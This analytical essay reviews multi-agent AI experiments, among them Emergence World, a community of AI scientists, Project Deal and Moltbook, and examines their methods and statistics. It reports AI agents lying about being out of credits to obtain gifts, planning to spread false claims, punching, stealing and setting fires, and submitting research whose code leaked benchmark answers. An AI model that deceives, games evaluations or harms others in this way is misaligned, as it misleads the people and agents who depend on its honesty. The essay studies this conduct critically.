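Emergence World counts a crime whenever an agent successfully uses one of the three tools for punching, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. This makes crimes easy to count, but a punch counts as much as a fire that closes a building for four hours. All ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm they did.

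The prompts also gave agents reasons to commit crimes. Agents had to maintain their influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do it, before adding that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist was told to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. Every world had the same prompts, so the prompts don't explain why the Claude and Gemini worlds differed so much, but they do make the crime totals a poor guide to how often these models would commit crimes elsewhere.

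The length of each run distorts the comparison further. The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day. In the mixed world, the number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests the agents may have developed some restraint. The company's web report gives a simpler explanation, that the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

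Some of the figures conflict. The web report lists 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 fires set by Flora, while the paper elsewhere gives 56. It also includes an act of intimidation by Kade, although intimidation is not one of the three crimes. The broad picture of a peaceful Claude world and a violent Gemini one still holds, but small differences between the worlds are not reliable.

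Stability is harder to measure than crime. Akkil and colleagues labelled each world themselves, using a rubric in which a world has collapsed if fewer than half its agents are still operating. By that definition, the GPT-5 mini and mixed worlds both collapsed. But they call the GPT-5 mini world dysfunctional, a label their rubric reserves for intact populations, and they call the mixed world complex.

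### Lying in a world without crime

Fortune (2026) described the Claude world as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. The Claude world also had the most confirmed deception of the five worlds. Agents told others they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them a credit, when the ledger showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world.

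The crime count doesn't include this failure of cooperation. A gift to an agent that is about to die helps the group keep its members, but if agents can get gifts by lying, agents that share lose credits to agents that don't need them. Agents may eventually stop believing real appeals for help.

The Claude world's lead in deceptions partly reflects how the researchers counted them and how long the world ran. They counted the same lie sent to five agents as five deceptions, and all the suspicious messages in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had 15 days in which to lie. The Grok agents told four confirmed lies in about four days, a daily rate similar to the Claude world's.

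To find the lies, the researchers had a Gemini model review all 70,489 actions from the five worlds, then checked what it flagged against the ledger and other records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 messages it flagged in the mixed world. The model had sometimes flagged reports of crimes as lies when the crimes had really happened. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals and no completed bribes across all five worlds.

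One claim that the paper lists as misinformation in the mixed world may have been an honest mistake. The surviving agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented. They wrote a welcome letter and planned Lux's arrival, but Lux never appeared. The claim about Lux was false because no such agent existed, but an agent that had seen the town hall's record had good reason to think Lux existed.

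### What 98% approval means

The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on their first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run, 98% of their votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber-stamp dynamic and consider 55–85% a healthier range.

The agents' prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, and the constitution required independent judgement. They still approved nearly everything, which suggests that they were agreeable, much like Seymour Cash when Claudius asked to treat customers leniently.

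The voting system probably exaggerated their agreement, though. A proposal needs support from seven of the ten agents, and the proposer counts automatically, so it passes as soon as six others vote for it. In the paper's three examples from the first day, exactly six agents voted before the law took effect. If voting closes at that point, a law that seven agents support and three oppose can be recorded as unanimous, as long as the supporters vote first. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

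High approval could also reflect successful cooperation, if agents consulted one another and proposed only laws that most of them wanted. Researchers could test this by putting a law to a vote in one copy of the world and its opposite in another. Agents that judge proposals on their merits should reject at least one, while merely agreeable agents would pass both. Researchers could also propose laws that cost most voters credits and benefit only the proposer.

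Whether the agents obeyed the laws they passed matters more for the question of lasting rules. The count of constitutional articles does not measure this, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge. The Claude world's 32 new articles show that its agents kept legislating, but not that the articles affected what they did. Altera measured obedience by checking how much tax its agents paid, but only for ten minutes after the law changed. Neither project checked whether agents still obeyed a law a week after writing it.

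Some of the laws may have affected how agents behaved. In the Claude world, agents planned two experiments in which they would deliberately spread false claims to see how others reacted. The paper connects these experiments with the laws that rewarded testable claims. If so, laws meant to make agents more honest gave some of them a reason to lie.

The administrator carried out some votes, so no agent could ignore their effects. In the mixed world, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, writing in its diary that this preserved "coherence". A vote for a testability rule, by contrast, has an effect only if agents remember the rule and choose to follow it.

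### Do agents pick up their neighbours' habits?

In the mixed world, agents lived alongside others whose models behaved very differently from their own. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that were violations in the mixed world with the share in the world where every agent used that model.

| Model | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
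| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. In its web report, the company goes further, suggesting that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers.

The Claude figure is weak support for this because it comes from only three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora burned down its home twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. That looks more like retaliation against a particular agent than a new norm, and Kade might have done the same in the Claude world if anyone there had burned down its home. Kade also took fewer actions in the Claude world, 1,826 compared with 4,122 in the mixed one. Even with the same rate of violations per action in both worlds, it would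 have had about a one in four chance of committing none in the Claude world. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the other nine Claude agents committed none there either.

The tenfold drop among Grok agents is more impressive, and less violent neighbours may well have caused it, but the Grok agents' roles also differed between the two worlds. The all-Grok average covers all ten roles. In the mixed world, the three Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini agents were the conflict mediator, resource strategist and behaviour analyst. A fairer comparison would use only the three roles that Grok held in both worlds.

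Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's model affects its behavior more than its role does. They point to the risk researcher, which committed violations in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world and 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed one. But agents with the same model also behaved very differently. In the mixed world, the Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 216 violations between them, while Anchor, also on Gemini, committed three. Anchor's low count is surprising because its instructions as conflict mediator explicitly encouraged confrontation. Running the mixed world again with the models assigned to different roles would help separate the effects of model and role.

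### What the comparison can support

Akkil and colleagues say their study does not rank the models, and differences between the models are a good reason not to use it as a ranking. They describe the models as cheaper versions at similar cost levels, but Claude Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, while the research group Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini as a smaller version of OpenAI's flagship. The Grok agents used a version with reasoning switched off. A larger OpenAI model might have recharged when needed, and Grok might have fought less with reasoning switched on. Fortune makes the comparison look more equal than it was by calling OpenAI's model ChatGPT.

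Consistent results across repeat runs are much better evidence than a single run. But the researchers don't say how many times they ran each world, which matters for rare outcomes. If the Grok world collapsed in three runs out of three, the true chance of collapse could still be as low as about 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. Adding more agents to each world would not solve this, because agents that fight, trade and vote together are not independent observations.

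It seems safe to conclude that these four models, with these prompts, produced very different societies, but it is less clear that time caused the differences. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to agents having ample time to develop distinct personalities, yet five of the Grok agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

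In Emergence's web report, Akkil and colleagues argue that training alone cannot reliably constrain autonomous agents and that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of future agents. Emergence builds autonomous agents for companies, according to the business news site Verdict, so it has a commercial interest in how people think such agents should be controlled. The experiment does illustrate the value of limits in software, since agents could not vote without going to the town hall. But the same software gave every agent a tool for burning down buildings, and removing that tool would have been the simplest way to stop the fires.

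## Can a community of research agents sustain shared standards for weeks?

The agents in Emergence World passed many laws, but nobody checked whether the agents still obeyed them a week later. Lasting standards are easier to check in a twelve-week community of research agents, because its agents published their code and data along with their claims. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors describe the community in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which they posted on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. The community's 936 agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

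### How the community worked

Schmidgall had already built a similar system, AgentRxiv, in which groups of agents posted reports to a shared preprint server so that each group could build on the others' results (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025). Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* that the 2026 community ran from mid-August to November. It grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35. Its topics included machine learning, solar physics and checks on medical research.

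The laboratories' human operators set topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, did that work. They opened 229 rooms in the shared chat workspace and exchanged about 9,500 messages. This was only about ten per agent, so they probably learned more about one another's work from the papers than from conversation.

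Maier reports that the agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code.

### Which standards took hold

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing, 32 times in total and often within hours. Agents in the AI Village had found this much harder. But it is not clear how many corrections were needed, because the other 42 agents may have made no mistakes or may have made some and not reported them.

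The agents also published negative results. Only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Maier says these habits arose without anyone imposing them, but the equal citations seem to have depended on the incentive of equal credit.

The first laboratory's standards do not seem to have spread to the others. Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models compare 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured pipeline for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but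 the difference was not statistically significant. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported the higher scores as agents producing more rigorous research than humans.

Those laboratories joined later, so they had less time to pick up good habits. But if the first laboratory's rigour came from its pipeline, the others would have needed to copy that pipeline, and reading the laboratory's papers may not have been enough.

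The scores are also doubtful because the Gemini models judged only the text. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 text-only judging set-ups using papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed this basic check. Maier does not say whether the two Gemini raters were among the 21.

The agents' most ambitious institution, the *Journal of Agent Research*, handled 1,408 reviews at a total cost of $52.65, or less than four cents each. One laboratory founded it in the community's final week, so it shows that agents can set up peer review quickly, but it ran too briefly to show whether they can sustain it.

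### Why access to the code mattered

The journal's referees normally read only the text of a submission. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that referees who read only the text cannot distinguish a weakness that a paper discloses from one that it hides.

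This makes the objection almost useless as a warning. If an editor receives equal numbers of flawed and corrected drafts, 11/(11 + 10), or 52%, of the drafts that draw the objection will be flawed, compared with 50% of all the drafts.

The editor did much better when it looked at code. While the referees were offline because their credits had run out, it read the programs behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

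- A program meant to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

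A referee who has only the paper must rely on the author's description of the experiment, which will omit any leak the author hasn't noticed. The code shows what the experiment actually did. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers only when they ran the code, but in this case the editor found the problems by reading it. Rerunning the third script would have overwritten the failures again and produced the same false success. Agents in the AI Village had a similar experience with Claude Opus 5's mathematics, when reading a program exposed defects that reruns had missed.

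Running code was most useful when agents wrote new tests. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that authors had deposited. Of the criticisms, 77 of the 156 that referees had rated major and 24 of the 120 rated minor overturned the main conclusion of the paper in question. The text-only referees raised useful suspicions, but an editor needed the data to find out which were right.

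In the community's other, less demanding audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that authors had not invented their numbers, but numbers can match the output files even if the experiment was unsound.

Agents were worst at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. But an experiment can easily be too small to detect a real effect. If a new method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, a standard significance test with 50 trials will miss the improvement about three times in four.

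In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger would not catch this mistake, because the errors really were in the output files, so someone had to recognize them as rate-limit errors.

Many of the agents also ran on the same model families, so they shared blind spots, as Cash and Claudius had. To avoid this, MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, draws each review panel from different model families where possible. Torres reports that agents there earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. The software enforces these rules, so no agent has to remember them.

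### Did the agents build on one another's work?

Agents cited one another, but Ahmad and colleagues found that their chains of citations were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. A baseline is necessary because even aimless citation produces long chains. Suppose each new study cites one earlier study at random. The average number of links from study number k back to the first is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

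For the 936th study, this is about 7.4. A chain of seven studies could look like a research programme developed over weeks even if each author had picked a paper at random.

Sharing results could also lead the agents to explore fewer ideas. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores converged on an early leader's idea instead of exploring others. Copying had helped in the AI Village's games contest because a finished game was clear evidence that the game was playable. An early research score is much weaker evidence that an idea will succeed. Suppose one direction in ten will eventually succeed. Six agents choosing independently have a 1 − 0.9⁶ chance, or about 47%, of including a good one. If five of them copy the first agent and its early score doesn't predict the final result, the chance is only 10%.

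The agents' largest research thread was continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies with 166 human papers:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

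In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves but didn't propose a solution. Comparing their work with the human papers is harsh on the agents, because those papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for new ideas. The agents' novelty scores were only 0.39 points lower than those of ordinary preprints, although these scores came from the text-only Gemini raters.

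### Did the agents persist, or only their archive?

A community can keep its standards either because the same agents stay and remember them, or because the archive, review process and rules remain for the agents' successors. Human science depends heavily on the second, since journals continue after their editors leave.

Maier does not say how long each of the 936 agents lasted or whether it remembered its earlier work. There were as many studies as agents, so each agent may have written one study and then stopped, or some may have written several and others none. The server, code, reviews and chat logs outlasted the individual projects, but the AI Village shows that agents can ignore an archive they have access to. To test whether the institutions sustained the standards, researchers could replace all the agents halfway through and see whether the newcomers corrected themselves as often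 as the original agents did.

Station, another 2026 project, does replace its agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) describe six agents that choose their own research directions. A run lasts 300 time steps, called ticks, and each active agent gives one response per tick. An ordinary agent must leave after at most 150 ticks, and its successor can inherit its name, private notes and research records. A new agent works without the community's shared knowledge for its first 20 ticks. After that, it can read an archive of papers checked by an AI reviewer and a public forum that keeps posts after their authors leave.

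Station has no central planner, but a Supervisor agent makes each of the other agents propose a research direction and pursue it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor is not allowed to suggest directions itself. It can remain in Station much longer than the other agents to provide continuity.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) instead keeps the same agents throughout a run, with their own identities and memory files. A team usually has three analysts that propose experiments and six agents that carry them out. All nine can see the current best model, a log of every experiment and a forum where they criticize proposals before spending computing time on them. Teams also keep a registry of dead ends to avoid repeating failed ideas. When progress stalls, the agents return to discussion and may form new teams.

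*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a much larger project that keeps both its leading agents and its institutions. A few hundred agents act as principal investigators and direct groups of other agents, for a total of about ten thousand. A human announces a budget and a broad topic, the investigators compete for grants, and a panel of AI judges scores their proposals.

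| Design | How long agents last | What they share | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research community | Unknown | Preprint server, code, data and chat | Operators set topics |
| Station | At most 150 of 300 ticks, except the Supervisor | Reviewed papers and a forum | Each agent, which must then keep to its proposal |
| AutoScientists | The whole run | Experiment log, forum and registry of dead ends | Agents, through discussion |
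| A Society of Researchers | Principal investigators persist across projects | Library of projects and papers | Principal investigators propose and a panel selects |

### How much does sharing help?

Du and Chung tested Station by giving it the main question from each of three published papers, without the answers or internet access. One question was whether a program that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles was forming plans internally. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

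Station recovered an average of 62.7% over three runs per question. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, which coordinates experiments through a central search procedure, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. Each of the other systems had at least as much experiment time as Station.

This is a large advantage, but Du and Chung do not credit it specifically to decentralization. Station combined models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while each run of the other systems used one company's model. The workflows also differed.

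In an ablation of Station, removing the Supervisor and a self-assessment that agents had to complete every 50 ticks cut recovery on the planning question from 75.8% to 57.9%. Without them, agents changed direction sooner and were less likely to build on earlier discoveries. This suggests that making agents stick with a project helped, although the researchers removed both parts at once and ran the reduced version only three times. Both versions had the archive and forum, so the ablation does not show what sharing contributed.

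Station also provides little evidence that a lasting archive helped later generations. By tick 100, before any agent had reached the age limit, the system had recovered 61.2% of the findings. The next 200 ticks, when successors took over, added only 1.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The successors may have made discoveries that were not in the original papers, which the score would not count. But one of the planning paper's authors rated 75% of the agents' proposals on other topics 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details.

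The comparison in AutoScientists is fairer in one respect, because Gao and colleagues gave its agents and a single-agent system, Autoresearch, the same underlying model and the same computing budget for experiments. Across 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists' average result beat 74.4% of the human entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66.1% for Autoresearch. The standard errors were about six and seven points, so the average difference is fairly uncertain. The largest gain over Autoresearch was in drug discovery, and the two tied in protein engineering.

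The difference was clearer when the systems tried to improve the training of a small language model. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach the performance that took Autoresearch 65. When both started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. Autoresearch's single agent may have run out of ideas that a group could still supply.

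The gain in this comparison could still have several causes. AutoScientists had nine agents, discussion before experiments and a shared record of failures, while Autoresearch had one agent following one line of work. Gao and colleagues found cases in the logs where agents dropped redundant proposals or took up another team's idea. These cases show how sharing can help, but not how much of the gain came from it.

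To measure that, researchers could give two groups the same agents and budget but let only one read the shared record. They would also need to vary when agents see it, given the crowding in Ahmad and colleagues' trials. To avoid such crowding, Asaria and colleagues hold conferences at intervals, so laboratories can test different approaches before they learn which one is ahead. They also prevent agents that check results from exchanging messages with the agents whose work they check.

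Their laboratories have at least kept a disagreement open. One reported a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one. Another rebuilt the whole experiment, counted the smaller model's training as part of the computing budget, and found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to using about 30% less computing power. Other laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages and did not all agree, so the human in charge has offered funding for a study to settle it. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a central planner, or with agents that have no institutions, on the same computing budget.

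## What happens when long-running agents serve different owners?

The laboratories in Asaria and colleagues' project compete for grants, but one human funds them all and benefits whichever of them turns out to be right. Most of the other agents so far also shared an owner. AI Digest runs every agent in the AI Village, even in the weeks when they compete, and Claudius and Seymour Cash worked for the same shop. When agents like these get in each other's way, they have a coordination problem, and their owner gains nothing from it.

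How well an agent treats others with the same owner is weak evidence of how it would treat an agent that works for somebody else. Telling a teammate everything it knows helps the agent's owner. If the agent is negotiating with a seller to buy a bicycle, the same openness could reveal the highest price its owner would pay. An agent that serves its owner faithfully may even have a reason to mislead everyone else.

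Since December 2025, three projects have brought together agents with different owners: an office marketplace, a month-long village and a social network. In each case, it matters whether an agent could gain by cheating and whether it would meet the same partner again. Repeated dealings protect cooperation only if the partner is likely enough to return and can recognize the agent that cheated.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

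Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Software picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal in a shared Slack channel, and the owners could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

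Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run was real. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The people and their goods were the same in all four runs, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for the same item. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

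| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku by about $2.50 per item, which is a lot when the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The owners hardly noticed the difference, giving Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its sales or prices.

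An agent can bargain hard without defecting, though. Suppose the bike's seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. The total gain is $50 either way, and both owners do better than without a deal. An agent defects if it breaks the agreement or hides something that would have stopped the other side from agreeing, such as a cracked frame.

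The agents had little opportunity to break an agreement, because their owners handed over the goods. They had some incentive to lie about an item's condition or invent a rival bidder, since either could have earned a higher price. Anthropic does not report checking for such lies, and says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent made up a story about having been busy moving into a new home. It gained nothing from this, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

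Few pairs of agents probably traded more than once. The 69 agents could form 2,346 pairs, so if they had chosen partners at random, only about seven of the 186 deals would have been with an earlier partner. Anthropic doesn't report the actual number. The owners, though, would keep seeing each other at work. One asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle because the other traders were his coworkers. Since the agents had no history with one another, any concern for reputation in this market came from relationships between the employees.

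### A month of personal agents at Edge Esmeralda

The owners also knew one another at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, that ran from 30 May to 27 June 2026. In a plan published beforehand, Edge Esmeralda (2026) expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any time. Anyone staying more than a day could have a personal agent. The organizers called this the Agent Village experiment, which is unrelated to AI Digest's AI Village.

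According to Edge Esmeralda's onboarding slides, *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), each agent had its own memory, ran separately from the others and came with $25 of model credits. Owners talked to their agents on Telegram. The agents shared a calendar, attendee directory and village wiki, and they asked their owners to confirm actions such as booking a place at an event.

According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, residents sent 4,866 messages to their 239 agents during the month, or about 20 per agent. At first, most people asked practical questions, such as where dinner was. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, or about 3.6 million per resident message, so they probably did much of their work in the background.

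Some of that work was matchmaking. A company called Index Network collected what residents were looking for, which ranged from a cofounder to a buyer for a spare bottle of milk, and identified possible matches. The two residents' agents then negotiated. Either agent could ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a better reason to meet, or turn the match down. The residents heard about the match only if both agents agreed to continue.

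| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes that residents told their agents | 505 | – |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 | – |
| Connections suggested to residents | 572 | 6% |
| Connections accepted, so that the people started chatting | 147 | 26% |

The agents held 11,593 negotiations, and 82% ended within two exchanges. A good filter should reject most matches quickly, but two exchanges leave little room for bargaining. Successful negotiations took a median of 4.9 seconds, while it took a median of 20 hours for both people to say yes. By then, many residents had more invitations than they could handle. Four or five people asked to meet Ivan Vendrov, one of the project's leaders, after a single talk.

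These figures show the stages at which matches dropped out, but Cosmos Institute gives no weekly numbers, so it is unclear whether people used their agents less as the month went on. It also does not say how many of the 147 chats led to a friendship or a project.

The agents' clearest success was solving a coordination problem. A resident wanted to organize a trip to the coast. The resident's agent mentioned this to other agents, and someone who heard about the plan from their own agent set up a group for it. Everyone involved wanted the trip and only needed to find the others.

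The organizers had expected more conflict. They announced in Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* that agents would help negotiate community decisions. Edge Esmeralda predicted that agents would trade time slots, access to venues and political support, and that some would adopt strategies their owners would not endorse, such as colluding against outsiders. The published results mention no such trades or collusion. They also do not measure how often agents misrepresented anything, so they are not evidence that the agents were honest.

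### Splitting $10,000 and sharing credits

Matchmaking gave agents only a weak incentive to cheat. An agent could have exaggerated its owner's achievements to get a meeting with a funder, but the funder could still decline, and a meeting obtained that way might not help the owner much. Two other parts of the experiment involved sharper conflicts.

In one case, residents used their agents to create 82 AI personas, called Sims, which could evaluate 35 proposals to a $10,000 community fund in the residents' place. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much extra value a proposal would produce at different levels of funding, and a program combined the estimates and distributed $1,000. Since the fund was fixed, money given to one proposal left less for the others. A Sim whose owner had submitted a proposal could therefore help that owner by overstating the proposal's value.

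Cosmos Institute doesn't say whether any Sim did this, but it lists recusal among the rules such a system would need. One owner thought their Sim had voted much as they would have. This suggests that the Sim represented its owner, but the owner might have said the same of a Sim that exaggerated on their behalf.

The other conflict was over model credits, which the agents shared and used up while each was only trying to help its owner. If 239 owners share a pool equally, an agent that spends a dollar from it costs its owner less than half a cent. Almost any task would then be worthwhile for the owner, even if the group would be better off without it. But there is no sign that the agents knew the credits were running out, so they may have caused the shortage without facing a choice between their owner and the group.

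Agents at Edge Esmeralda had more chance to meet again than those in Project Deal. If all the negotiations were between the village's own agents, each took part in about 97, with up to 238 possible partners. They also had memories that lasted the month. But nobody has reported how often the same two agents negotiated, or whether an agent ever treated another differently because of what the other had done before. The Sims faced the same fund ten times, but they evaluated proposals independently, so they had no obvious way to punish a fund that exaggerated.

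### Roles and joint work on Moltbook

The agents on Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, mostly belonged to people who did not know each other. The site resembles Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Their owners run them with OpenClaw, open-source software that typically wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write something.

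*Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) described the agents as interacting "without human participation". Yee later revised the study with a different co-author and retitled it *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026). The revised version analyses 90,704 agents over the site's first three weeks.

To look for roles, Yee and Koh grouped agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions. They found six groups, but 93.5% of agents were in one group that did very little. 4.9% were active contributors, and 1.5% connected different parts of the network. These groups reflect levels and patterns of activity, so they are "roles" in a much looser sense than farmer in Project Sid or publisher in the AI Village. Yee and Koh also pooled the three weeks, so the groups don't show whether an agent kept its position from week to week.

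Yee and Koh studied the spread of information by tracking phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents. An agent became more likely to use a phrase the more often it had seen it, but each further exposure added less. In a second analysis, of how soon agents adopted a phrase, each extra exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret both results as signs of saturation, but the results conflict, because exposure initially raises adoption in the first analysis and lowers it throughout in the second. Two agents can also use the same two words without either having copied the other, especially if they run on the same model.

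The test of joint problem solving is the most relevant to cooperation. Out of 60,045 technical threads, Yee and Koh found 164 in which at least three agents exchanged at least five comments over half an hour or more. They scored each thread from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for containing code, up to 0.3 for the quality of the comments, 0.2 for including tests and 0.2 for code that Python could parse. Only 11 threads (6.7%) scored at least 0.5, the threshold for success.

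The group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent threads that had a similar number of comments and came from the same community. If scores followed a bell curve, the average group thread would score lower than about four in five single-agent threads.

This does not show that working together made the agents worse. As Yee and Koh acknowledge, a thread that attracts several agents for half an hour may be about a harder problem. The score also caps threads without code at 0.3, even if the agents solve the problem in words. And these agents had not agreed to produce anything together. Tekofsky's report that single agents did about as well as the whole AI Village is better evidence, because that group and the single agents had the same goals.

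### How much of Moltbook was human?

Some of Moltbook's most famous posts, in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare war on humanity, probably came from people. The main evidence in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is timing. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt one at any moment. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, so a low result means regular posting.

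Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% figure probably underestimates how many agents ran on their own. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time. Its score will be about √(1 − q), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71 without any human help. A single long outage can also push an otherwise perfectly regular agent above 1. But a person who schedules their own posts can be mistaken for an autonomous agent.

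Li found some support for his method when a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have more attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or request the posts.

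People continued to steer their agents in the months that followed. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June and surveyed 53 owners. About two-thirds of these owners changed their agent's set-up at least once a week. One owner said in an interview that he had told his agent to focus on food affordability, then broadened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, and Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted a post, so the overall share of human writing is unknown.

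Agents often repeated themselves. Lai and colleagues measured how much an agent's posts in a given week differed in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents followed for eight weeks averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users, and agents' scores fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. An earlier study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), had found that individual agents stayed diverse, but such a gradual decline would have been easy to miss in the site's first weeks.

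### Temptation among strangers

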